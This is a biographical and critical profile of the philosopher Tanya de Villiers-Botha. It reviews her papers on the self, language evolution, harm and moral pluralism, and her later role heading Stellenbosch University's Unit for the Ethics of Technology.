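# Tanya de Villiers-Botha: Stellenbosch philosopher and the ethics of technology

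## Who is Tanya de Villiers-Botha, and what did she train in?

Tanya de Villiers-Botha is a South African philosopher who chairs the Department of Philosophy at Stellenbosch University and heads its Unit for the Ethics of Technology. Readers will mostly come across her work on artificial intelligence, on questions such as how online platforms steer children, what AI means for universities, and what use a superintelligent machine would be. She trained in the philosophy of mind and language, and for her first decade in print she wrote about what a self is and how minds evolved, before turning to these subjects.

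Her career in outline:

- 2000 to 2004: three papers on the self with the philosopher Paul Cilliers, one of them also with Vasti Roodt
- 2002: MA in philosophy, Stellenbosch University
- 2006: DPhil (doctorate) in philosophy, Stellenbosch University
- 2007 to 2011: papers of her own on language, mind and evolution
- 2014 to 2020: papers on moral psychology, harm and metaethics (the study of what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true)
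- 2021 onwards: papers on the ethics of AI and data

Neither the Unit for the Ethics of Technology's *People* page nor her official Stellenbosch University staff page, *Dr Tanya de Villiers-Botha*, lists her first degree or the date of her first lecturing post. She published her early work as Tanya de Villiers. By 2010, when a revised version of her first paper came out as a book chapter, she was publishing as de Villiers-Botha.

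### Paul Cilliers and complex systems

Cilliers taught philosophy at Stellenbosch and wrote *Complexity and Postmodernism* (1998), in which he read the science of complex systems alongside French thinkers such as Jacques Derrida. He advised de Villiers's doctorate and wrote three papers with her before she finished it. He died on 31 July 2011 while supervising another Stellenbosch doctorate, *The problem of complexity* (2012).

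A complex system has many interacting parts, and its behaviour arises from the relations between them, so nobody can work it out by examining each part separately. Brains, languages and economies are the usual examples. Each ant in a colony can do only a few things, yet the colony as a whole adapts flexibly to its surroundings. Complexity theorists call such a pattern an emergent property. It arises from the parts' interactions, disappears when the system is taken apart, and in turn affects the parts that produced it.

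In *The Complex ‘I’*, published two years before her master's degree, Cilliers and de Villiers (2000) listed ten features of complex systems. Their argument relies mostly on five of them. Each part responds only to what is near it and has no information about the whole. Effects are out of proportion to their causes, so a small event can have a large result. Effects also feed back into whatever produced them. The system's history helps shape what it does now. Finally, the system is open, exchanging so much energy and information with its environment that the boundary between the two depends partly on who is describing the system.

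They then applied all ten to the self. Some people influence a person deeply and others hardly at all. The books and friends people choose reflect their existing views and then change those views. Nobody is aware of their whole self at once, and much of what makes people who they are never reaches consciousness. On this account, consciousness is an emergent property of the network, not a central controller.

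Cilliers and de Villiers criticized René Descartes, who looked for a mind that could be certain of itself without help from the body or the world, and Jean-Paul Sartre, who held that people are what they make of themselves. Sartre's view requires a chooser who already stands apart from circumstances, and they asked where such a chooser would come from.

The list fits the self rather loosely. The "elements" of a self include childhood memories, books, bodily health and other people, and it is hard to think of a life that would not fit. This looseness would be a serious fault in a scientific hypothesis, but it matters less here because Cilliers and de Villiers only wanted a way of talking about identity that does not start from a self-contained unit.

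### The self as a story

In her master's thesis, *Complexity and the self*, De Villiers (2002) applied the same idea to the problem of the self. Western philosophers have mostly approached this problem as dualists, treating mind and body as two different kinds of thing, and she thought this had hindered understanding. Drawing on Sigmund Freud, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, the biologist Richard Dawkins and Cilliers, she proposed that the self is an emergent property of a complex system.

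De Villiers treated the self as material, a position that invites the charge of crude materialism, or reducing a person to brain tissue. She answered that the self belongs to a larger system that includes both the mental apparatus and its environment, by which she meant culture. The two interact through memes, Dawkins's word for units of culture that pass from mind to mind by copying, much as genes pass between generations. A self is then a complex of memes. She concluded that the way to study it is through narrative, which stays within the material world without reducing the self to physics. On this view, even a full description of someone's neurons would leave out a large part of the system, though nothing in the system is immaterial.

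In *The Formation of the Self. Nietzsche and Complexity* (2002), Cilliers, de Villiers and Roodt addressed another worry, that if the self has no fixed core, it is not obvious whom to hold responsible for anything. Roodt had joined the department as a lecturer in 2001 and later became dean of the faculty, according to Bizcommunity's *Philosophy professor Vasti Roodt is the first woman dean*.

Friedrich Nietzsche called the self a fiction but also urged people to become a self. The three authors reconciled these claims by treating identity as a performance, in which people become someone by acting. Memory connects one act to the next, which allows people to keep promises, while some forgetting protects their courage to act. The three found a parallel in complexity theory, where a self has no essence but does have patterns that limit what anyone can truthfully say about it. The self is therefore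 neither arbitrary nor fully determined.

Their ethical conclusion rests on the claim that a complex system has no simpler equivalent, so everyone who describes a person leaves something out. No higher rule settles what to leave out, so whoever does the describing has to choose and must answer for the choice. This shows that judgement is unavoidable, but not which judgements are right, and Cilliers and colleagues said openly that they were not deriving an ethical code. They added a more pointed political warning that people who think they know what a subject is will also think they know what others "really are" and how to treat them.

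De Villiers and Cilliers gave the fullest version of the theory in *Narrating the self* (2004), which works through Freud and Dennett in detail. In an unfinished project of 1895, Freud had described the mind as a network of neurons with a quantity of excitation flowing through it. A hungry infant builds up excitation that it cannot discharge alone. When someone feeds it, the excitation drains away, and the route it took through the neurons becomes easier to take again. In Freud's account, that easier route is a memory, so memory comes before consciousness and most mental life is unconscious. De Villiers and Cilliers regarded this network as a classic complex system, although Freud did not have that concept.

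They followed Dennett in rejecting the "Cartesian Theatre", his name for a single place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner observer to watch. He proposed instead that many processes run in parallel and keep revising one another's drafts. On this view, the self is the story a human organism tells other people and itself about who it is.

De Villiers and Cilliers accepted the story but rejected the memes. Dennett had described memes as copying themselves by gaining access to human minds. To de Villiers and Cilliers, this made memes seem like agents with interests of their own, which brought back in another form the little person in the theatre that Dennett had rejected. Dennett argued that the memes that spread are mostly good for us. They found this unconvincing and cited the body image of someone with anorexia, an idea that takes firm hold and harms the person who has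 it. They also noticed that memes were absent from Dennett's later book *Kinds of Minds* (1996). In 2002 de Villiers had defined the self as a complex of memes, but two years later she and Cilliers denied that it was one.

They replace memes with language and culture, which they treat as influential parts of the environment with no purposes of their own. The brain picks out recurring patterns in the system and treats them as a single agent. It thereby adopts towards itself what Dennett called the intentional stance, the habit of predicting a thing's behaviour by assuming that it acts rationally on its goals. The result takes the form of a story because a useful model of oneself has to connect the past with the present and what may come next. People learn how to build such a story by hearing other people's. The system as a whole produces the story, without an inner author. A self stays recognisable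 over the years because its existing organisation governs which new elements can become part of it.

This also removes an apparent conflict with the earlier Nietzsche paper's claim that no single, well-structured narrative can capture a self's history. The story frames a much larger set of mostly unconscious patterns and leaves most of them out.

De Villiers and Cilliers located the puzzle in the gap between what is known about neurons and what is known about psychology. "Emergence" is a name for what happens in that gap, but they did not show how a given arrangement of neurons and conversations yields a given story. They claimed only that a wholly material self is plausible. Their argument for this is reasonable, since it removes one motive for believing in an immaterial self, namely that no single part of the brain looks like a self.

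### Mind, language and evolution

Language had become central to her account of the self, and her doctorate was about where language came from. In *Mind and language*, De Villiers (2006) surveyed twentieth-century theories of mind and language through the work of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, the linguist Noam Chomsky, Derrida, and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. She argued that many seemingly insurmountable problems in theories of cognition stem from the metaphysical framework in which philosophers first posed the questions. Despite resistance from many philosophers, she argued for approaching both mind and language through neo-Darwinism, the theory that combines natural selection with genetics.

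The method is easier to see in a journal article that she submitted in January of the same year. In *Why Peirce matters*, De Villiers (2007) defended Deacon's book *The Symbolic Species* (1997) against a critic, Stephen Cowley. Deacon's thesis is that language and the human brain evolved together, each adapting to the other. Chomsky had argued that children hear too few sentences to work out the rules of grammar, so some of that grammar must be innate. Deacon argued instead that languages children could not easily learn died out, and the survivors suit the way children learn. In his account, a small child's poor memory for detail and short attention span help, because the child misses the particulars and catches the larger patterns. Human brains did evolve to be good at this kind of learning, with an enlarged prefrontal cortex among other things, but without ready-made rules or symbols.

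According to de Villiers, Cowley objected that Deacon still pictured the brain as handling words as internal tokens that stand for things. Meaning would then occur in a private domain cut off from experience. Cowley instead recommended an "integrational" approach, which treats language as something people acquire and practise socially, and brain activity as inseparable from it.

De Villiers thought Cowley had misunderstood the word "symbol". Deacon took the term from Peirce, for whom a sign always involves the sign itself, its object, and an interpretant, the response that connects the two for somebody. Peirce sorted signs by how this connection works.

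- An icon resembles its object. A statue of a mythical creature is an icon whether or not the creature ever existed.
- An index has a causal link with its object, or regularly occurs together with it. A thermometer is an index of temperature, and goes on being one when nobody is looking.
- A symbol depends on convention. Words are symbols, and so is musical notation.

Deacon arranged these in a hierarchy. The lowest level is simple recognition, where an animal takes one thing as the same as another. By combining enough recognitions, it can learn that smoke goes with fire, which is an index. Most animal communication stops at this level, and so does a trained animal that has learned to produce a sign on cue. To learn symbols, the learner has to shift attention from how each word pairs with a thing to how the words combine with one another. A word then keeps its meaning when its object is absent,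 because its relations to other words fix that meaning, and this lets people talk about justice or dragons.

She replied to Cowley that, on Deacon's ladder, an inner token paired with an outer object would be an index, not a symbol. Symbolic reference consists of relations among many tokens, spread across the brain and learned from a particular community of speakers, so there is no inner item for Cowley to object to and nothing private about the process. She concluded that the integrational approach would add very little, because Deacon already held that brains, experience and language are inseparable.

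She seems to be right about the meaning of "symbol", at least on the passages she quotes. She conceded that Deacon sometimes writes of neural "tokens", a word she thought less apt than "interpretant". She also wrote that his account of what first pushed human ancestors towards symbols is the weakest part of his theory, and that how the brain carries out symbolic interpretation was still unknown. Her own case is weakest where she says that the brain must encode information somehow and asks, in effect, who could deny it. Some theorists of embodied cognition do deny it, or at least deny that encoding is the right description, and a critic with Cowley's sympathies could have challenged her on this.

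### The absence of Darwin

By 2011, De Villiers-Botha had moved from defending one evolutionary theory to criticizing her discipline for ignoring evolutionary theories in general. In *Peculiarities in Mind; Or, on the Absence of Darwin*, she observed that few if any standard anthologies in the philosophy of mind mentioned evolution, even in their sections on materialism. She attributed this to historical accident and faulty assumptions, not to philosophers having considered the theory and rejected it.

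The accident was one of timing. Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, but he could not explain how offspring inherit variations, and the earth seemed too young for natural selection to have run its course. Biologists fully reinstated the theory only in the 1930s, after they had combined it with genetics. In the meantime, a few philosophers tried to apply it to the mind. William James and Peirce could not explain how mindless matter could give rise to experience or free will, and both retreated into metaphysics. James posited a neutral stuff underlying mind and matter, while Peirce described matter as a kind of exhausted mind. John Dewey went further towards a biological view, but analytic philosophers took little notice.

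Bertrand Russell dismissed "evolutionism" in 1914 and declared logic the essence of philosophy. His successors studied the mind by analysing the language people use to report their experiences. In 1936, Alan Turing described an abstract computing machine. Such a machine can be built out of almost anything, so researchers who modelled the mind on it saw no need to ask what brains are made of or how they came about.

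She argued that evolutionary history limits what a mind can be and do, and that it is foolhardy to theorise about the mind while ignoring those limits. She thought science would leave some questions to philosophers, who would still have to examine assumptions, clarify concepts and think through the moral consequences of scientific findings. But if they disregarded the evolutionary work, she argued, scientists would take over the study of consciousness, perception and the rest of the subject, and philosophy of mind would become obsolete.

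De Villiers-Botha considered one principled defence of the status quo, José Luis Bermúdez's argument that experiments cannot refute claims about the metaphysics of mind, so philosophers may legitimately work on them in isolation. She asked what would be left for philosophers of mind if they kept strictly to that division, and suspected that it would be puzzles of their own making. Her question challenges the defence more than it refutes it, because someone who thinks, as David Chalmers does, that subjective experience poses a problem no physical account can solve could answer that this problem would be left.

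Her complaint that philosophy of mind neglects Darwin is also partly true by definition. She defined philosophy of mind as traditional, metaphysical work by philosophers who see no need to consult the sciences, and put those who do consult them under philosophy of cognitive science. Dennett, Ruth Millikan, Peter Carruthers and Kim Sterelny had all made extensive use of evolution, but under this definition they hardly count against her. The evidence from the anthologies is the stronger part of her case because it does not depend on the definition.

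She suggested that this neglect also mattered for artificial intelligence. Researchers had tried to reproduce thought by manipulating symbols according to rules, with no body, environment or past, and she doubted that a mind could be a disembodied logic machine. Her 2011 criticism concerned hand-written, symbolic programs and does not apply directly to large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind today's chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

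## What did she argue in moral philosophy?

De Villiers-Botha wanted philosophers of mind to learn from biology, but she was wary of drawing moral conclusions from how humans happen to feel and judge. She criticized attempts to do this in two of her four papers on morality, and examined what it means to harm someone in the other two.

### Feelings and obligations

Philosophers usually credit David Hume with the principle that a description of how things are cannot by itself establish how anyone ought to act. They call it Hume's law, or the is–ought gap. The American philosopher Jesse Prinz claimed in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007) to have at least partly bridged this gap.

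Prinz is a naturalist in metaethics, meaning he explains morality using only the kinds of facts that the sciences study, in his case facts about emotions. Rik Peels (2014), in *Hume's Law Violated?*, set out the argument step by step. A person has a "prescriptive sentiment" towards an act if they are disposed to do it, to feel bad if they don't, and to condemn others who don't. On Prinz's theory, anyone who has that sentiment has an obligation to do the act. So if Smith has a prescriptive sentiment towards giving to charity, Smith has an obligation to give. The premises only describe Smith and the meaning of "ought", yet the conclusion is that Smith has an obligation. Prinz inferred that people could discover their obligations by collecting data about their sentiments, as a social scientist would.

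Prinz accepted some odd results, such as that sadists have an obligation to be cruel. He used "ought" more strictly, holding that a speaker can truly say that someone else ought to do something only if both of them have the sentiment. Someone who detests cruelty therefore cannot truly say that the sadist ought to be cruel, or that the sadist ought to be kind.

In *How not to be a metaethical naturalist*, De Villiers-Botha (2014) argued that Prinz does not bridge the is-ought gap in any meaningful way. She thought this mattered a good deal because Prinz went on to criticize traditional ethical theories, to defend the possibility of moral progress despite his relativism, and to claim that any naturalistic metaethics should be able to bridge the gap.

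Peels independently reached a similar conclusion. He argued that saying Smith has an obligation, in Prinz's sense, only reports one of Smith's emotional dispositions. A friend who knows that Smith is nearly bankrupt can accept the report and still tell Smith to keep the money. And if Smith has a prescriptive sentiment in favour of racial discrimination, the theory implies that Smith has an obligation to discriminate, which is not what anyone ordinarily means by "obligation".

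Prinz could answer that a naturalist has nothing else to offer, and that obligations do feel binding to the people who have them. That would be consistent, but it changes the meaning of "obligation" and does not close the original gap. In *Naturalizing Metaethics*, Prinz (2015) still called a form of relativist sentimentalism the best-supported theory.

### Better or worse off than what?

Most moral theories forbid harm, but few define it. De Villiers-Botha's next paper, *Harm* (2018), examined the most widely supported definition, the counterfactual comparative account. It holds that an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it. The philosopher Ben Bradley considered this the best definition available but still thought it hopeless. He recommended that moral philosophers stop using the concept of harm, mainly because of two problems.

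The omission problem is that failing to give a present can count as a harm. In Bradley's example, Batman has bought golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. If Robin's well-being is 50 without the clubs and would have been 55 with them, he is 5 points worse off, so Batman counts as having harmed him. Most people would say that Robin has merely missed out on something nice. By the same reasoning, anyone with spare cash harms nearly every stranger they pass by not giving them money.

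The pre-emption problem is that a serious injury can count as no harm because something worse would have happened otherwise. In a case from Alastair Norcross, a violent man called Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher and permanently damages her windpipe. Had he not been taking anger management classes, he would have dismembered her. If her well-being was 50 beforehand, is 30 now, and would have been 5 after the dismemberment, the account compares 30 with 5. It therefore implies that Knight did not harm her but benefited her by 25 points.

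Nathan Hanna (2015) defended the account in another article titled *Harm*. On omissions, he pointed out that not giving someone a present may not be an event at all, in which case the definition does not apply. If Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, that decision is an event. But without it Batman might have dithered, and Robin would have been no better off. Hanna accepted that Batman harms Robin in the golf clubs case. He reasoned that the Joker harms Robin by getting Batman to change his mind, so the change of mind must also harm Robin, if only slightly.

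De Villiers-Botha replied that the first defence rewards thoughtlessness. If Batman thinks of giving Robin $100 and decides not to, an event has occurred and he may have harmed Robin. But if he is so selfish that helping never occurs to him, he has done nothing wrong by this test, even when Robin is drowning in front of him. Her answer about the Batmobile is less successful. She objected that Robin would not be better off if Batman dithered, but Hanna's argument doesn't require that. If Robin is equally well off whether Batman refuses or dithers, the refusal has not made him worse off. She made a stronger point when she asked how anyone could tell which alternative would have come about.

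She also considered the golf clubs case without the Joker. Batman buys the clubs for Robin, but changes his mind and keeps them. The account still counts this as a harm, which still seems wrong. She concluded that Hanna had neither defended such verdicts in general nor found a principled line between harmful and harmless failures to benefit. She did not discuss one line he had suggested, which was to count a loss as a harm only above a certain size. Robin's loss of 5 points might then be too small to count, but missing out on a large gift would still be a harm.

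On pre-emption, Hanna distinguished pro tanto harm, which is harm in one respect, from overall harm. A surgeon's incision hurts the patient but leaves them better off overall, and the choking could be similar. De Villiers-Botha answered that a surgeon has to cut to cure the patient, whereas the crushed windpipe served no such purpose and merely happened to the philosopher in place of something worse.

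Hanna also proposed a special rule for free acts, which is to compare each one with the closest possible world in which the agent does not freely do anything of that type. Choking and dismembering both come from an intention to hurt, so the right comparison is a world in which Knight leaves the philosopher alone. She would be at 50 in that world, so the choking leaves her 20 points worse off.

This gives the expected answer, but de Villiers-Botha thought Hanna had added the rule only to get that answer. In her best argument against Hanna, she changed the story so that the philosopher damages her windpipe by tripping over a book, and the fall saves her from a runaway lawnmower that would have dismembered her. The numbers are still 30 and 5, and her injury is the same, but the rule doesn't apply because there is no free act. *The preemption problem*, which separately examines attempts to save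 the account, also concludes that none of them work.

She traced both problems to one cause. When people judge whether someone has been harmed, they consider how well that person's life is going, as well as how it might have gone. Readers assume that Robin is doing fine, so Batman's decision to keep the golf clubs hardly seems to harm him. If Robin had clinical depression, his psychiatrist had recommended golf and he couldn't afford clubs, the same decision would look much more like a harm.

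The example doesn't quite isolate her point, because the clubs are presumably worth more to a depressed Robin. If they would have raised him from 10 to 30, the counterfactual account already implies a larger harm. She needed a case where the gap stays at 5 and only the starting level changes.

Defenders had also presented the account as neutral about well-being, since it works whether a good life consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or something else. She called this neutrality illusory. Nobody can assign levels of well-being without some theory of it, and Hanna himself suggested that one way to avoid the problem in the golf clubs case is to adopt a theory on which the clubs make no difference to Robin. But a defender can say that "neutral" only ever meant compatible with every theory, so the account can need a theory without favouring one.

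### A definition without comparisons

De Villiers-Botha wanted to keep the concept of harm, and in *Harm as negative prudential value* (2020) she proposed her own definition. Prudential value is the value something has for a particular being, from that being's perspective. It need not involve thought. Mice try not to be eaten, so being eaten has negative prudential value for them. A toaster has no welfare, so people can damage it but not harm it.

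Her full definition applies to any being that can value things in this broad sense. Such a being suffers harm from an event or state of affairs if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- It knows about the event, which has significant negative prudential value for it.
- It will find out about the event in future, and the event will have significant negative prudential value for it then.
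- The event would have significant negative prudential value for it if it knew about the event, or were able to make the relevant value judgements, given its prudential constitution.

A being's prudential constitution is whatever makes it value some things and not others. This includes its evolutionary heritage, its individual development and, for humans, culture. The last condition covers beings who cannot appreciate what is happening to them, such as a severely cognitively impaired person whom researchers exploit without causing discomfort. It also helps with unfamiliar events, such as an algorithm processing someone's browsing history.

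Whether Robin is harmed now depends on how bad going without the golf clubs is from Robin's own point of view, rather than on the 5-point gap. Normally it isn't significantly bad, just as diners don't normally mind that the next table has not bought them a meal. The philosopher does mind her damaged windpipe, so she has suffered harm regardless of what Knight would otherwise have done.

Both answers can change once the people involved learn more. Robin might be badly upset to discover that Batman bought him a present and kept it, and the definition would then count this as a harm. De Villiers-Botha could accept that, since on her view calling something a harm does not make it wrong. The philosopher's case is harder for her to accept. De Villiers-Botha allowed people to revise their judgements, and gave the example of an employee who resents a compulsory flu vaccination, survives a deadly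 outbreak and then decides that the vaccination was not a harm. If the philosopher learns what Knight would have done and reasons the same way, the definition implies that the choking did not harm her, which is the result it was supposed to avoid.

A common objection to non-comparative accounts of harm is that they miss harms to people who are still doing well. In *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, Charlotte Unruh (2024) gives the example of an exceptional athlete who takes a drug that lowers her ability. If harm means being badly off, she may not have been harmed. Unruh (2022) argued in *A Hybrid Account of Harm* for combining the non-comparative approach with a comparison between a person's present and earlier condition.

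De Villiers-Botha's version can account for the athlete, who presumably hates what has happened to her. But she hates it because she used to be better, so her reasons include the comparison that the definition leaves out. The account is still consistent, but it is less of an alternative to comparison than it first appears.

The definition's implications for people who value things that are bad for them are harder to accept. On this view, smoking does not harm a well-informed smoker who still values it. De Villiers-Botha even allowed that a rape victim who comes to love the resulting child could, in principle, later decide that on balance she had not suffered harm. She said this seems odd because such a reassessment is so unlikely. But that doesn't answer the objection, which is about what would be true if someone did make it.

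Published replies to her work on harm are hard to find, but philosophers continue to debate the counterfactual account. *Doing Harm* (2023) still deals with the example of Robin's golf clubs. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg define harm in terms of negative influence on well-being, which is close to her 2018 diagnosis.

### Do people condemn harmless acts?

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued for a form of moral pluralism, on which people judge right and wrong on several independent grounds, not just harm and fairness. Some philosophers have used his findings to criticize ethical theories based on preventing harm. In *Haidt et al.'s Case for Moral Pluralism Revisited* (2020), de Villiers-Botha re-examined an influential experiment behind Haidt's pluralism, which he and his colleagues published in 1993.

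The researchers presented stories to people of high and low socio-economic status in two Brazilian cities and Philadelphia. Five of the stories described acts that the researchers considered offensive but harmless. In one, a family eats its pet dog after an accident kills it. In another, a woman cleans her bathroom with an old national flag. In a third, a man has sex with a dead chicken and then cooks it. The researchers also included control stories, such as one in which a girl pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him.

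The researchers asked whether the act had hurt anyone, and if so, who and how, and whether seeing it would bother the participant. Most high-status Philadelphians took a permissive view of the offensive acts, while most low-status participants in Recife condemned them. Yet the high- and low-status groups did not differ much in how often they said that someone was hurt. Haidt and colleagues concluded that some people were condemning the acts for reasons other than harm. The study became one of the bases of Moral Foundations Theory, which proposes at least five innate foundations of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

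De Villiers-Botha objected that the question about hurt could not show that participants thought the acts harmless. "Hurt" is narrower than "harm" and suggests physical injury or wounded feelings. In the swing story, it referred to a physical injury, and the separate question about being bothered implied that other kinds of upset didn't count. Asking about "anyone" also directs attention to individual people. Someone who thought that eating the dog offended God or damaged the community could answer no and still condemn it as harmful. Richard Shweder had already found people in India who believed that breaking food and sexual taboos harmed souls, the dead and the gods.

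Her suggestion that participants may have counted their own disgust as a harm is weaker. On average across the groups, 73% said the disgusting stories would bother them, including many who did not condemn the acts. Disgust alone therefore cannot explain why the groups disagreed. She would have to add that low-status participants were more likely to regard offence as harm, which the study did not measure.

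She showed that harm remains a possible explanation of the results. She also suggested that all of Haidt's foundations might reduce to harm, which is much harder to establish. Low-status participants judged a child who ignored a school uniform rule more harshly than a man who ate with his hands. She took this as a sign that they saw harm to the school's authority, but a pluralist would say they were respecting authority, and the result fits both readings. If every offence against God, school or community counts as harm, it is hard to see what evidence could count against her suggestion. She made a similar criticism of the psychologist Kurt Gray, who holds that all moral judgements involve perceived harm, arguing that his concept of harm was too broad.

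Her criticism matters most for the dispute between Haidt and Gray. Haidt and his colleagues had repeatedly answered Gray by citing the 1993 participants, who condemned acts they said had hurt nobody. If the question did not measure harm, this answer fails, whether or not Gray's own theory is right. Haidt does not appear to have replied to her in print.

She also argued that the flaws had contaminated later work, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose designers cited the 1993 study. The citation does not show that the flaws carried over, since the questionnaire contains different questions. Stephen Butterfill's lecture notes, *Moral Pluralism*, describe a 2012 study by van Leeuwen and colleagues in which a region's history of infectious disease predicted how strongly people endorsed loyalty, authority and purity, but not care or fairness. If all five were concerns about harm,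 something else would have to explain why disease was linked to only three of them.

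## How did she come to the ethics of technology, and what is her role at Stellenbosch?

De Villiers-Botha turned to the ethics of technology between about 2018 and 2021. She does not appear to have explained why in any published interview or article. Judging by the dates of her papers, her students' theses and her posts, she started with personal data and online platforms and moved on to chatbots later.

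### From harm to data

She had been on the staff of the philosophy department since about 2010. *Tanya de Villiers-Botha*, a profile on the website of Casa África, a Spanish public institution that promotes ties with Africa, lists no paper of hers later than 2018. It does not include AI or data among her interests, which it gives as the philosophy of mind and cognitive science, the philosophy of science, the philosophy of evolutionary biology, metaethics and ethics.

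Her 2020 definition of harm, with its example of the browsing-history algorithm, allows for harms that the victim never discovers, so it is useful for thinking about companies that collect data unnoticed. This links her moral philosophy to her later work on technology, but she has not said that one led to the other.

The first firm date for De Villiers-Botha's work on the ethics of technology is 2021, when she and James Smith, a master's student, published a paper in *AI & Society* on how online platforms steer children. Stellenbosch created the Unit for the Ethics of Technology the same year. She supervised Smith's thesis, *Nowhere to Hide*, on how "big data aggregation" violates privacy. Aggregation combines many separate records about a person, which can reveal far more than any one of them. Smith graduated with distinction in 2023, according to Stellenbosch University's *Annual Report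 2023*, which covers the Centre for Applied Ethics. A scholarship from the university's School for Data Science and Computational Thinking allowed him to finish. It is not clear whether Smith or De Villiers-Botha suggested the subject.

Her next paper on technology, in 2022, was about Google's personalised search results. An earlier version of Stellenbosch University's *Unit for the Ethics of Technology* page also reflects this emphasis on data, listing her speciality within applied ethics as "digital ethics". The current version lists "AI ethics" instead.

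She also coordinates a research group on these subjects. Stellenbosch University's *Data and Computational Ethics Research Group* lists her and eight colleagues with their topics. Vasti Roodt, her co-author on Nietzsche two decades earlier, works on trust and big data, and JP Smit works on privacy. Minka Woermann studies what businesses owe people whose data they hold, while Susan Hall and Andrea Palk work on data in medicine and medical research. De Villiers-Botha's topics are data ethics and the ethics of AI, machines and robots.

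The group has no stated founding date, so it is weaker evidence for when she changed subjects. Its list of collaborators includes a postdoctoral researcher whom Stellenbosch appointed in December 2023, so the list is no older than that. The group itself may be older, and it could have been founded before or after the Unit.

The department may partly explain her move into the ethics of technology. Anton van Niekerk, who founded the Centre for Applied Ethics in 1990, wrote in 1992 that its work did not yet reflect the philosophy staff's main research interests. By 2023 all the department's academics were involved in the Centre, and five headed its units. The Centre had added a unit for social and political ethics in 2019 and one for technology in 2021. Whatever her own reasons for taking on the technology unit, de Villiers-Botha was an obvious choice, as a philosopher of mind who had already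 written about harm.

She also belongs to a wider university project, "Data & A.I. Ethics for Africa", which includes lawyers, computer scientists and IT staff. According to Stellenbosch University's *The Public Squares Teams*, the project is based on the premise that many research groups in the global north study these problems but little is known about how they arise in Africa. The project aims to set a research agenda and develop solutions for the continent.

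### The Unit and its members

The Centre for Applied Ethics is part of the philosophy department but has its own director and governing body. Its five units cover bioethics, business ethics, environmental ethics, social and political ethics, and technology. Everyone with a permanent post in the department automatically belongs to the Centre. The department chair formally appoints the Centre's director and unit heads, and the governing body ratifies the appointments. If those rules have not changed since 2023, de Villiers-Botha, as chair, is now formally responsible for appointing the head of the Unit, a post she holds herself.

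According to Stellenbosch University's *Unit for the Ethics of Technology*, the Unit's two main aims are to give people from different disciplines a place to work on ethical questions about technology and to apply academic research to the practical problems of people who make technology or use it every day. Its scope runs from design and development to people's attitudes towards the technology they use.

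De Villiers-Botha was head of the Unit by January 2023. The Unit for the Ethics of Technology also lists five research associates:

- Fabio Tollon, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Edinburgh, works on AI, moral responsibility and free will.
- Niël Conradie, a postdoctoral researcher at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, works on responsibility and the philosophy of action. In 2023 he published an article on collective responsibility for autonomous military systems.
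- Lize Alberts, an assistant professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, studies how automated systems treat the people who use them, including interfaces that use social cues to manipulate users.
- Filippos Stamatiou, a postdoctoral fellow at Stellenbosch, works on responsibility in AI, luck and the philosophy of action.
- Nathan Walker, who joined in September 2024, teaches AI ethics and law at Rutgers University in the United States and specialises in human rights and the First Amendment.

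Three of the five work on moral responsibility, where a well-known problem is the "responsibility gap". An automated system may injure someone when its designers could not have predicted what it would do and its operator had no real control over it. Someone seems answerable to the victim, but it is hard to say who. In 2023 Tollon gave a talk on the problem in Prague with the subtitle *Old Wine in New Bottles*, which suggests he doubts how new it is.

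Only two of the Unit's members, de Villiers-Botha and Stamatiou, are based at Stellenbosch. Four of the associates work in Europe or the United States. Conradie and Alberts both took philosophy degrees at Stellenbosch before moving abroad, and Alberts also worked as a student researcher at Google. The associates give a small department access to people in larger research centres. But they have their own employers and projects, and their publications are little evidence of what the Unit does as a group.

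People in the department also study AI outside the Unit. In 2023 a master's student in bioethics completed a thesis on AI in healthcare under Palk's supervision. Other members of the department supervised two doctoral students, one working on medical AI in Botswana and the other on what the development of superintelligence would mean for non-human life.

### A year of her work

De Villiers-Botha wrote the Unit's part of the Centre's report for 2023. It is the most detailed public record of a year of her work, though it is mainly a list of activities, with little about their results. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, she spent much of 2023 explaining such systems to people outside philosophy.

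Her largest industry project was an ethics framework for AI and data, which she and the School for Data Science and Computational Thinking developed for Standard Bank, one of South Africa's biggest banks. In May she contributed to a workshop with the School and the bank on ethics and bias in machine learning. She did not describe the framework's contents in the report or say whether the bank had adopted it, so outsiders cannot judge whether it restricts the bank's use of customer data or mostly restates general principles.

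She also coordinated and presented a short course, *Introduction to Data and AI Ethics*, for two groups of corporate clients, again with the School. Another run of the course had weekly online lectures from 5 May to 2 June.

Within the university, the most pressing question was how chatbots would affect teaching. She recorded a narrated slide presentation for staff on large language models and their possible effects on learning and assessment. She spoke on the same subject at a faculty workshop in May and in an online seminar in September. On 11 May she addressed a Johannesburg colloquium held by the Council on Higher Education, South Africa's statutory advisory body for universities, and later turned that talk into a paper.

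In September she went to the Technical University of Munich for the Responsible AI Forum, where she joined a panel on global perspectives on AI ethics and gave a paper on chatbots and online search. In November she spoke about bias in AI to a Stellenbosch group on race, human categorisation and science. She was a member of the group's committee.

She gave five radio interviews, one of them in two parts, explaining to Pretoria FM listeners what artificial intelligence is. At the Woordfees, Stellenbosch's annual arts festival, she took part in a panel on when the AI bubble would burst. She also spoke about AI ethics to the Socratic Society of a retirement village.

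The list leaves out a panel in January, recorded in iono.fm's *Digital Natives* (2023), on whose worldview should be the template for AI morality. The other guests were Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who headed the philosophy department at the University of Pretoria, and Johan Steyn, who chaired an AI group at South Africa's professional institute for information technology.

She reported no journal article for 2023. She published only two opinion pieces that year, and most of her other work on AI was advice, teaching and talks. This suits a unit whose purpose is partly practical, but it gives other philosophers less to assess.

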